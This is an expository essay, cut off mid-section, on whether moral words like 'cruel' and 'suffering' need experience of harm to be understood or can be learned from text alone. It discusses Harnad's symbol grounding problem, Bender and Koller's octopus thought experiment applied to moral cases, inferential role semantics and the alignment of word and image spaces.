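# Whether moral concepts must be grounded in experience of harm and welfare, or can be learned from text

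## Moral words and the problem of connecting words to the world

Moral concepts, such as cruelty, suffering, fairness and wrongness, are the ones people use to judge how someone has acted or what someone has gone through. Most people learn them as small children, during the events they apply to. A four-year-old whose older brother twists her arm until she cries may hear her mother say that this is cruel. The child can then connect the word to the ache in her arm, her brother's grin and her mother's anger. A few weeks later, she calls a boy cruel for pulling a cat's tail.

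A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, learns the same word from sentences. "Cruel" appears many thousands of times in novels, court reports and arguments about zoos, near "heartless", "mock" and "for fun". The child and the model will both answer "cruel" when asked about the cat's tail, but philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the two answers express the same concept. Some hold that a concept like cruelty depends on felt pain, on having something to lose, or on living among other people. Others think that the relations among words are enough, perhaps with images or human feedback added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" even on the broader question of whether models understand what they read and write.

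### How a language model learns a word

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) outlines how language models are trained. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a text runs "Leaving the dog out in the snow was cruel", and after "was" the model gave "cruel" a probability of 0.04 and "cold" 0.10. The training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numerical weights on its internal connections, to make "cruel" a little more probable after those words and the alternatives a little less, and moves on to the next token. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has more than 100 billion parameters, and models of its kind train on hundreds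 of billions of words.

Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even though nobody gives the model definitions. The vector for "cruel" is close to the one for "brutal" and far from the one for "Tuesday". Linguists in the 1950s had already proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis.

Most current models go through further training. In human feedback training, people judge the model's outputs, and developers adjust the model towards the outputs people prefer. In multimodal training, the data include images or video, so a photograph of a cowering dog and a caption about it can also get similar vectors. A learner trained only on text is therefore a simplification of current systems, but it is still the best case for finding out what can be learned from text alone.

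### Harnad's dictionary

The worry about such learners predates language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols defined only by other symbols could be about anything in the world. He gives the example of someone who has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Every entry explains one unknown string of characters with other unknown strings, so the learner can go from entry to entry forever without finding out what any string means.

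Harnad thinks an adult who already speaks a language might be able to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, though with great difficulty. She could work much as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because she knows the world and can guess what people write about. He thinks this would be impossible for someone with no first language, and adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. The footnote matters more now than it did in 1990, because a language model's training data resembles a library much more than a dictionary. It is also where Harnad relies most on intuition, since he does not prove that statistics over a whole library would leave a learner no better off than a dictionary would.

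Circular definitions are easy to find in English. Dictionaries define "cruel" in terms of causing suffering and "suffering" in terms of pain, and they often define "pain" in terms of suffering.

Harnad's solution starts from perception. A learner who has seen enough horses comes to detect the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" then names whatever the learner picks out by those features. "Stripes" is learned the same way. Someone who has learned both words but has never seen a zebra can then recognise one at first sight, knowing only that it is a horse with stripes. Harnad therefore requires direct experience only for a bottom layer of words, and "cruel" could well be built from other words, as "zebra" is, by combining pain, intention and enjoyment or indifference.

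The size of the layer depends partly on how definitions link words to one another. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must know by some other means in order to learn all the rest from definitions. If you draw an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, the answer is the size of the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no loops. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, puts the number at about 1,000. Many different sets of roughly that size would work, and he warns that dictionaries for adults are a poor guide to the order in which children learn. This limits how moral words can be learned, because every loop must contain at least one word from the set. If a dictionary explains "pain" by "suffering" and "suffering" by "pain", the learner must learn at least one of the two without the dictionary.

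Under Harnad's 1990 standard, a system's symbols have meaning of their own when the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. A robot that could do this as well as a human could tell people in pain from people who are pretending, and act accordingly, without ever having felt pain itself. Harnad concedes that meeting the standard does not guarantee subjective meaning. The dictionary argument therefore supports requiring perception and action in addition to text, but requiring felt pain takes another premise. Harnad offers one when he holds that it feels like something to understand a sentence, and that GPT-4 lacks both this feeling and grounding. He treats these as two separate problems, and so should anyone who applies his argument to moral concepts.

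### Five kinds of grounding

A language model learns its vectors from patterns in real usage, whereas the symbols Harnad had in mind were arbitrary marks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem remains, with a "carousel of numbers" in place of the circle of symbols. They also point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections, all of which the word "cruel" can illustrate.

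| Kind of grounding | What it connects | With the word "cruel" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | The word is about cruel acts themselves, such as the brother's twisting of the arm |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the sensory or motor states of the same system | The sound of a cry, the sight of a flinch, the ache in one's own arm |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Heartless", "kind", and the step from "that was cruel" to "it was bad of him" |
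| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word and another's | Two neighbours work out whether they both count leaving a dog alone all day as cruel |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A chatbot looks up the animal cruelty statute before it answers |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds tie one representation to another. A stored image of a flinch is itself a representation, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a flinch. Relations among words leave a similar gap. Indefinitely many networks of words are internally consistent, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world.

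Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate sensing from reference. Imagine an implant that records everything its wearer perceives and does from birth. Millions of people wear one, and engineers train a model to predict the recordings. The model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for, yet it would have learned entirely from other people's contact with the world. The case also bears on moral words, though Coelho Mollo and Millière do not pursue this. The recordings would include the sensory signals of every broken arm and every humiliation the wearers suffered, but learning to predict those signals seems different from being in pain.

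In his blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) agrees that the problem concerns reference, but argues that reference depends on the capacity to recognise and handle the things words refer to, which a system that deals only in words lacks. He considers the reply that models borrow their grounding from human writers, as blind people borrow knowledge of colour from the sighted. He answers that blind people connect what they hear to their own direct experience through other senses, whereas a model has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not require the capacity for recognition and set a weaker condition for reference. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they propose that an internal state refers to something when it carries information about that thing and a process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that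 language models can meet both conditions without images or bodies, and their most direct argument appeals to fine-tuning, including training on human feedback.

The answer depends heavily on how "grounding" is defined, and a definition alone can settle it. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) defines the grounding of a symbol as a process in which an agent updates its model of the world by experiencing situations where the symbol is relevant, with the agent's goals guiding what counts as relevant. Under this definition, a learner with no goals cannot ground moral words such as "cruel" or ordinary words such as "teapot".

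### Referring, possessing, understanding and caring

A model's word "cruelty" may refer to cruelty without the model understanding what cruelty is. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. When people ask whether a machine "knows what cruelty is", they could be asking about at least four things, and reference is the least demanding of them. For example, a boy who picked up the word "sadism" from his sister, and thinks it is a kind of theft, can still ask what sadism is. His question is about sadism because he borrows the word from people who know how to use it.

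Possessing a concept means being able to think with it and apply it correctly, which can be a matter of degree. Someone who has the concept of cruelty can tell a dentist from a torturer although both cause pain, and can see that mocking a stammer may be cruel although it causes no physical injury. Some philosophers require more. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) follows Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, for whom grasping a concept involves giving and asking for reasons, taking on commitments, and answering for them to other members of a community. If this view is right, having any concept, moral or not, involves taking part in social life.

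Understanding why cruelty is wrong takes more than using the word correctly. A young child may apply "cruel" without mistakes but, when asked why cruelty is bad, be able to say only that it makes her mother angry. She hasn't connected the wrongness to what happens to the victim.

On the ordinary view, someone can have a moral concept without caring about the harm it concerns. A skilled tormentor needs a very good grasp of what frightens and humiliates people, and he may be able to explain perfectly well why others condemn him, but he doesn't mind hurting people, or he enjoys it. Some philosophers would say that his grasp of the concept must be defective somewhere.

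Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. If Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument succeeds, it establishes reference but leaves the other three open. When a model sorts hundreds of unfamiliar actions into cruel and harmless ones, the result bears on possession but is very weak evidence of caring, since the tormentor would also score high.

### Which words might need which experience

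Moral words differ in kind, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. The claim that understanding a moral word requires experience is easiest to defend for words that name feelings, such as "suffering", "agony" and "grief". A person who has never felt anything of the sort is plausibly missing part of what these words are about. The required experience would be felt pain, or more broadly any state that feels bad.

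Words like "cruel", "generous", "selfish" and "courageous" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers have long disputed whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. If cruelty involves suffering, grounding "cruel" may require whatever grounding "suffering" requires. Its evaluative side might require something more, such as a capacity for indignation or guilt. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) raises the possibility that the traits behind words like "courageous" and "fair" make sense only to an agent who understands how they relate to her own experience, beliefs and desires. He leaves open whether a computational system could have what is required to ground such words.

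Stenseke classes "fair" as a thick word, and it does express an evaluation. Its distinctive feature is that it concerns how people stand in relation to one another. No sensation goes with an unfair division of a cake, and the child with the small slice sees the same plate as the child with the large one. Harnad remarks that conveying even "unfair" by gestures alone would take the talents of the French mime Marcel Marceau. If "fair" depends on experience, the most likely candidates are sharing, taking turns, making agreements, and sometimes losing out.

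At the far end are thin words such as "wrong" and "ought", which express an evaluation but describe almost nothing. Logicians have stated some of the rules for using these words as axioms. A standard one is O(A → B) → (OA → OB), where O means "it is obligatory that". For example, if you ought to make sure that you ring your aunt if you visit her, and you ought to visit her, then you ought to ring her. A computer can apply this rule without any experience, but also without knowing which visits anyone ought to make. Patterns of inference make up a larger share of the meaning of thin words than of "agony". Motivation might still be missing, since many philosophers doubt that a person who calls something wrong but is never in the least moved by it means what others mean.

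### How much the claim asserts

The claim that moral concepts need experience has stronger and weaker readings. The weakest is developmental: human beings usually learn moral concepts through experience. Harnad's account of learning supports this reading. He imagines a castaway who has only mushrooms to eat, some of them toxic, and must learn to tell them apart by trial and error. He holds that animals and infants sort much of the world this way before they have words. Children plausibly learn to tell fair shares from unfair ones in the same way. Hardly anyone disputes the developmental reading, but it settles little about machines, because the way people usually learn a concept may not be the only way to learn it.

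On a stronger reading, experience improves a person's use of the concept. Someone who has lived with chronic pain, for example, may spot it in a colleague whom everyone else thinks is just bad-tempered. If this is right, learners without the experience should make more mistakes or draw cruder distinctions, which researchers can test, though learners who did both could still have the concept.

On the strongest reading, a learner that lacks the experience cannot have the concept, however much it reads. One clear case of a learner with the concept but without the experience would refute this, while no amount of evidence about ordinary childhoods could establish it. Its plausibility depends heavily on the word and on what "having" the concept means. It is quite plausible that nobody can fully possess the concept of agony without ever having felt bad, but there is almost no reason to think that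 nobody can refer to fairness without having shared a cake. Defenders of the strong reading therefore need an argument from principle. The argument that has dominated the debate about language models is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 story of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable, which they use to defend an equally strong claim about text in general.

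## The octopus thought experiment applied to moral words

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

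How long O can pass as B depends on what A writes about. Most of her messages are small talk, and Bender and Koller allow that O may do well here, because such chat is mainly social and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends detailed instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so he writes "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and Bender and Koller say he would fail the test here, provided A survived long enough to notice.

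Bender and Koller wrote the octopus paper to settle a long argument on Twitter over whether language models understand language. "It did not put an end to it," Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025).

### The argument behind the story

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. If B types "Is it raining there?", he may be curious about the weather or hinting that A should bring in her washing, so the same e belongs to more than one pair. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same whenever the expression is used. A listener uses her knowledge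 of English to get from e to s, then guesses i from what she knows about the speaker and the situation. Communicative intents are about something outside language, which can be a physical object, a bank account or an imaginary world.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language.
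3. A learner trained only on form gets the expressions without the intents or the things they are about.
4. Expressions alone, in any quantity, do not contain enough information to work out which intents go with them.
5. So a learner trained only on form cannot come to understand language.
6. Replying sensibly to an unlimited range of new messages requires understanding them.
7. So such a learner will sooner or later give itself away.

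Steps 1 to 5 are about understanding, while steps 6 and 7 add a prediction about behaviour. The claim about understanding and the prediction are easy to confuse because the story illustrates both at once.

### Cruelty or rough play

Bender and Koller do not discuss moral words, so the following version was written for this reference. Two more castaways, Finn and Marek, have washed up on A's island. A writes that Finn keeps pushing Marek's head under in the lagoon and calling him a drowned rat. Marek laughs, but this morning he wouldn't come swimming. Finn says it's a game. A asks whether this is cruelty or just rough play. By now O has cut the cable. In the years of messages he has read, A and B called plenty of people cruel, including B's old headmaster and a cousin of A's who drowned kittens.

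The easiest test for O is to judge the description. He could reply "That sounds cruel to me" because B said such things about people who held someone down, and A might well accept it. If Bender and Koller are right, O can pass this test in familiar cases without understanding his own verdict. The verdict could also be wrong, because O's task is to sound like B. If B thought the headmaster's beatings were good for the boys, an octopus that imitated B perfectly would tell A that a ducking does no harm.

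Another test is whether O can recognise cruelty on sight. Suppose O swims into the lagoon and watches Finn duck Marek on two days, once in fun and once to frighten him. Bender and Koller's argument predicts that O will fail, since they hold that O could not pick out which of several physical alternatives a word refers to. But this failure would show little about moral words, because O has never had a chance to connect any word with any sight. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) grants that a language model cannot by itself carry out instructions in the world, but maintains that it could in principle master language much as a person does.

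In the hardest test, O has to give advice on a new case. Weeks later, Finn has stopped the duckings, but every few evenings he falsely tells Marek that he has seen a ship's light, and Marek runs to the beach and waits there half the night. A asks whether she should say something, and to which of them. No earlier message describes anything similar, and Finn never touches Marek. To give good advice, O has to work out what the hope of rescue means to a castaway, what Finn gets out of the trick and what he might do if A confronts him. This is the moral counterpart of the bear example. If the argument is right, O will eventually fail such a test, though perhaps not the first time.

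### A word with nothing to point at

A can't hold up cruelty the way she can hold up a coconut. She can point to Finn's hand on Marek's head, but a friend's hand might look the same in a game they both enjoy. Even after watching everything that happened in the lagoon, A still has to ask B whether it was cruel. Because seeing helps less with "cruel" than with "coconut", O's inability to see events on the island is less of a disadvantage in learning the moral word.

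This doesn't exempt "cruel" from the argument, since the relation M pairs expressions with intents, not objects. Someone who calls Finn cruel usually wants to condemn him or get him to stop. Her statement is about Marek's distress and Finn's attitude to it, both of which lie outside language.

It matters which theory of meaning one holds. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the octopus lacks meaning if meaning is reference alone. If meaning also includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents what it refers to, a model's representations may carry some of it. The missing reference seems a serious loss for "coconut". The meaning of "cruel" depends more on a way of thinking about an act, as harm that someone inflicts knowingly and enjoys or doesn't mind, and O has read a lot about that.

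Some cruelty also consists of words. If Finn tormented Marek only by what he said, A could type it out, and O would have access to the observable side of the act itself. A and B can even be cruel to each other over the cable. Suppose B sneers at a poem A has sent him, A doesn't write for four days, and B apologises. O has then observed a cruel act, one of its effects and an attempt to make up for it, all in the medium where they happened. He has missed how A felt during those four days, which anyone who thinks the concept requires felt pain will consider the main thing.

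Bender and Koller's concession about small talk also applies to some moral conversation. When A complains that her sister never thanked her for a wedding present, she only wants to hear "How ungrateful!", and what her sister actually did hardly matters. Her questions about Finn are more like her messages about the catapult and the bear, because the right answer depends on facts about Marek, and a wrong answer could leave him to drown. People often accept sympathy in reply to both kinds of message, so "That sounds awful, trust your instincts" can pass as an answer just as "Cool idea, great job!" can for the catapult. This makes O harder to test.

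### Whether text lacks the signal

The argument depends mostly on premises 3 and 4. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student in language processing, examined them in his essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He thinks the story is meant to show what B has and O lacks, and that critics misread it when they treat it as an exam for O. But he doubts that text lacks as much as Bender and Koller suppose, and he uses one of their own examples to argue this.

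Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and must then say what a program outputs. They call the test unfair because code does not include information on how to run it. They admit that much published code contains unit tests, short checks that state what a function should return for a given input, but reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Michael disagrees, arguing that a model has to work out the value of f(x) to predict how a line that begins "assertEquals(f(x)," will continue, and that nobody needs to tell it that the line is special.

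Moral text has counterparts to unit tests. A court report gives the facts and then the verdict, and an advice column gives the complaint and then the columnist's opinion. In a quarrel, one person writes "I was only joking" and the other replies "It wasn't a joke to me", so the text contains both a stated intent and a challenge to it. For a model, predicting the verdict from the facts is very like O's first test. These checks are less reliable than Java's because a computer can run a program to see whether an assertion holds, but nothing similar confirms that a columnist was right.

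Text also gives a skewed sample. Michael notes that people tend to mention what is unusual, so "black sheep" is a common phrase although most sheep are white. Writers probably describe people who drown kittens more often, relative to their number, than people who let a friend go on hoping. Michael adds that nothing in a language model's training separates facts from commonly held beliefs. A model could therefore learn very well what people call cruel without distinguishing it from what is cruel, and this would matter wherever people are often wrong.

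Michael's other argument is about colour. Suppose O has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of these terms mean. He then comes ashore, and A demonstrates the scales. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. In the conference discussion of the paper, Bender accepted that a "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner a long way.

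If so, the dispute is over how large the toehold must be. It may be small for visible things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map a language model's word vectors onto vectors from image models. O might similarly learn "cruel", "spiteful" and "callous" once someone has connected "pain", "fear" and "on purpose" to the world for him. A can show him a light colour, but it is much less obvious what she could show him to explain "pain".

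Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares O to an astronomer. Early astronomers could only watch the sky, and they first explained the planets' movements with elaborate earth-centred theories. Many theories fitted the observations, and a preference for simple ones helped astronomers select the better theory. O could likewise consider every theory of what happens above the water and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. A theory on which the islanders can be hurt, and mind being hurt, would explain many messages about bruises, apologies and revenge. The comparison slightly overstates O's access to evidence, because O sees only what others write, whereas astronomers saw the planets themselves. Guerzhoy concludes only that he knows of no clear reason why O could not succeed.

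*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that premise 1 concerns understanding expressions, not representing the world, so even a correct theory of the islands might not satisfy it.

A formal result seems to favour Bender and Koller. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables, so that M here is a single meaning and not Bender and Koller's relation. They write

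H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left side is the average uncertainty about the meaning left once one has the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the part the context removes. From this they derive an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the utterance alone, however much text it has trained on. If people say "drowned rat" equally often to tease a friend and to humiliate someone, nobody who has only those two words can tell teasing from humiliation more than half the time.

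Cheng and Cotterell's tests on real language fit the theory. In Mandarin, speakers can drop a pronoun when the context makes it clear. Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of them without the pronoun. They calculated that no system could identify the intended pronoun in more than about 93% of the lines. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", was right for 85%. None of the six models they tested did much better than the rule, although three of them had also trained on images.

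The limit applies to a reader who sees only the utterance, though. O has also read all the earlier conversation, including the message about Marek refusing to swim, and Cheng and Cotterell count that conversation as part of the context. B has never seen the lagoon either. If A sends only the words "drowned rat", B can't tell teasing from humiliation any better than O can. B may do better with a fuller message because he has been ducked himself, or at least has been a boy among other boys, but the theorem doesn't show whether that kind of background is necessary.

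### The prediction that O would be found out

Bender and Koller tested their prediction in December 2019 on GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text. They had it continue a passage in which a man chased by a bear, with only sticks to defend himself, asks a survivalist for help. One of the five continuations began "Take one stick and punch the bear", and another suggested placing the sticks over your head. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals". Its continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

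The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. Within months, OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3, which was also trained only on text. Michael recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the same prompts. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy cites later work in which even small models learned to add whole numbers. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked how a learner's built-in biases can lead it to form a model of whatever the text describes.

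Michael considers the GPT-2 trial weak evidence in any case. O spends years learning to reply as B would, which is what the test requires. GPT-2 instead learned to continue web pages, and a web page about a man and a bear may well continue with a joke. He considers GPT-3's advice equally weak evidence, since the model had probably read official guidance on bears and could approximately repeat it. This is a reason to prefer cases like the false ship's light, which O can't answer by repeating what B once said about a headmaster.

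Current chatbots give competent advice about catapults and bears, and *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) treats the Turing test as something models can now pass. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller call O's situation a weak form of the test because A has no reason to suspect that she isn't talking to a person, though O has to keep passing as one for as long as A goes on writing.

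These successes bear less directly on step 5, because most current models have also trained on images or human feedback. Bender and Koller say that a model might learn some meaning from such data. Cheng and Cotterell see the move beyond text as partly vindicating their scepticism. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* objects that people still use the octopus to dismiss all language models, including those that meet Bender and Koller's criteria for grounding. It also argues that the octopus argument fails for models trained on text alone.

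The general prediction is only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose O, so it is harder to refute than the prediction about arithmetic. But suppose O advises A well about Finn, and about every other quarrel on the island, for the rest of her life. Step 7 would then be false, and we would have to reject either step 5 or step 6. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) considers a definition on which a system understands language if it appears to do so to an average interrogator in an unrestricted conversation. By that definition, O would understand A. The definition works poorly for moral words if the average interrogator is content with sympathy, but better if she asks hard questions and checks how the advice turns out.

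Bender and Koller could instead keep step 5 and give up step 6. They consider a similar move for translation. They write that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as well as models trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same move for O would be to say that good moral advice doesn't require understanding either. That is close to the philosopher John Searle's position in his Chinese Room argument, where a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rules. Michael stresses that Bender and Koller originally made a different claim, that O's ignorance would show. Without that claim, their case rests entirely on premises 1 to 4, and no conversation with O could count against it.

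*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, found researchers about evenly divided on whether language models understand language. The failed prediction about arithmetic is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what text cannot teach. It is weaker evidence about whether text can teach what cruelty is, because a written sum contains everything needed to check the answer, while A's message about the lagoon leaves out most of what happened there.

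## Whether the relations among words are enough

Bender and Koller place meaning outside language, but many philosophers think much of it comes from relations among words. According to inferential role semantics, also known as conceptual role semantics, a word gets its meaning from its connections to other words, to evidence and to action. The octopus has spent years studying the connections among words, so if the theory is right, he has been learning at least part of what they mean.

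In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use the theory to answer the octopus argument. They point out that people understand "justice" and "wit" although neither word has an obvious referent. Even "postage stamp" depends less on visible objects than it seems to. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house, we would still recognise them as stamps because people buy them and attach them to mail to have it delivered. Nobody considers all the possible stamps when learning the word, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that its meaning comes mainly from its relations to words such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

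They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others, and they think meaning comes in degrees. People who had never heard of hydrogen still meant something by "water", and chemistry later enriched the concept. Similarly, an octopus that can't pick out a coconut would still mean something by "coconut".

### The inferential role of "cruel"

A may call Finn's trick with the false ship's light cruel if she learns that he knew there was no ship, knew how much Marek hoped for one and enjoyed watching him wait. She would take the word back if she learned that Finn really had seen a light or that Marek was in on the joke. Calling the trick cruel commits her to saying that Finn treated Marek badly, that Marek has good reason to be angry and that Finn ought to stop. She also has to distinguish "cruel" from "careless" and "strict". A careless man doesn't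 notice the harm he does, and a strict teacher upsets a pupil for what she thinks is the pupil's own good.

A language model can find all of these steps in text. Piantadosi and Hill think text is a good source because people's concepts produced it. One can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a learner might likewise work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. They also cite a mathematical result showing that a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. A record that looks sparse can therefore contain a lot of information, though nobody has proved a similar result for moral writing.

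But part of a word's conceptual role lies outside sentences. When A sees Finn push Marek under and says "That's cruel", she moves from perception to language. When she thinks of a cutting remark, decides it would be cruel and keeps quiet, she moves from language to action. Chrisman, in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, calls a role "wide" if it includes such moves and "narrow" if it stops at states of mind, such as intentions. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even inferentialism has to tie meanings to some interaction with the world. The claim that relations among words are enough is therefore stronger than inferential role semantics, since even a narrow role can end in an intention.

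### Moral words and choice

Chrisman sketches part of the role of "wrong" in a way that leads to an intention:

belief that an act causes needless suffering → belief that it is wrong → intention not to do it

On one reading, which Chrisman finds in the work of the philosopher Simon Blackburn, the arrows are tendencies in how people think. Wedgwood (2001), in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, takes the meaning of moral words to come from their role in practical reasoning, and he understands that role through rules of rationality. His rule for "better" is roughly:

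belief that x is, all things considered, better for me to do than y → preference for doing x over doing y

A man who thinks it would be better to ring his mother than to watch television, but doesn't prefer ringing her, breaks the rule that people should prefer what they think is better. He may still have the concept "better", as long as he has some disposition to follow the rule. "Cruel" is less closely tied to choice, since a doctor may think it cruel to tell a patient the truth and still think it the better thing to do.

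A model can learn from text that people who write "it would be wrong" often add "so I won't". This helps it predict other people's preferences, but Wedgwood's rule requires a preference of one's own. Piantadosi and Hill think that large models probably plan implicitly as they produce language, but concede that they lack knowledge of the goals and desires that drive people's use of words. Suppose a chatbot says that a joke about a classmate's stammer would be cruel and then declines to write it. To count this as a step from judgment to choice, one would need to know that the judgment caused the refusal and didn't merely accompany it.

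Wedgwood also claims that a moral word's role in practical reasoning determines which property it stands for, if it stands for one. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that he "cannot get so much for so little". For example, two clans might each have a word that guides choice exactly as "better" does, but one applies it to forgiving insults and the other to avenging them. We cannot tell from the shared role whether the clans disagree about one property or are talking about two. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual role semantics and the reference of moral concepts*, favours narrow roles that include desire-like states, and he too denies that they give moral concepts the kind of referent Wedgwood wants.

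Other philosophers think the role lies in how people treat a speaker, rather than inside the speaker. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a position in a normative practice as a standing that people confer as they keep score of one another's commitments, not a capacity that a system has or lacks. On this view, a model could reproduce every inference about cruelty and still lack that standing if nobody treated it as answerable for what it said.

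### Matching word spaces to image spaces

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard agrees with Bender and Koller that words must connect to the world, but he thinks a learner can recover the connection from text. People's use of words reflects the world they live in, so the space of word vectors should have roughly the same shape as the space a vision system learns from photographs. A learner could then match words to images by aligning the two spaces, much as you can usually identify the harbours on an unlabelled map by laying it over a labelled map of the same coast.

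Søgaard imagines a radio that listens to talk shows and has a camera with a single pixel. From the talk shows, it learns that people use "violet" much as they use "purple", and "yellow" rather differently from "turquoise". If the colour words are related to one another in the same way as the colours the camera detects, the radio can work out which word goes with which colour. Søgaard makes an exception for the case where all the colour words are equally different from one another, because many ways of matching them to colours would then fit equally well.

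Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp collect evidence of shared structure in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. In one study, researchers matched a vision model to a language model without any labelled pictures, then used the match to sort photographs into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In a simulation of early word learning, a learner that already knew about 21 concepts correctly matched two new words to two new pictures about 80% of the time, and one that knew 83 did so about 90% of the time.

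Søgaard's experiment tests a weaker claim than his argument makes, because it uses some known pairs of words and pictures to find the mapping. For 68% of the pictures he then tested, the right word was among the hundred nearest of 79,059 candidates. This is far better than chance, but a learner would still have to pick the right word from a hundred candidates for each picture.

Most of this evidence concerns visible things, such as objects and colours. It is much less clear which space researchers should match with moral vocabulary. Finn's playful duckings may look the same in photographs as the cruel ones, and photographs of pain show only outward signs such as flinches and bandages. Ramidi and Scharp also report matches between language models and brain recordings, so researchers might one day match "pain" to recordings from people in pain, which would connect the word to a brain state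 that accompanies the feeling.

Ramidi and Scharp warn that the shared structure may exist only because all the data come from human beings on Earth. This is a problem for researchers who hope to find a universal structure of meaning. It is a smaller problem for moral words, because most of them are about human life on Earth.

### The same structure in many places

A learner who has only text has no second space to match. The mathematician Max Newman made an objection in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell, that shows how little structure alone can tell such a learner. Let W be a set of words and R a relation among them, such as closeness in the vector space. Let D be any collection with as many members as W, for example some pebbles on a beach, and let f pair each word with a different pebble. Now define a relation S on the pebbles:

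S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds.

We defined S so that the pebbles under S have the same structure as the words under R. If the words were about whatever shares their structure, they would be about the pebbles as much as about anything else. From the structure alone, we can learn only how many things there must be.

One can reply that S is artificial, and that only relations which matter independently should count, such as similarity between colours or one event causing another. This rules out the pebbles, but it adds a restriction that isn't part of the structure, and it may still leave more than one match. If a rearrangement σ of the things in D preserves all the permitted relations, then f and σ∘f (f followed by σ) fit the words equally well. Søgaard's equally distant colours are an example.

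### Swapping pain and pleasure

The same thing can happen with moral words. Suppose a learner knows only these sentences:

1. Pain is the opposite of pleasure.
2. People avoid pain.
3. People seek pleasure.

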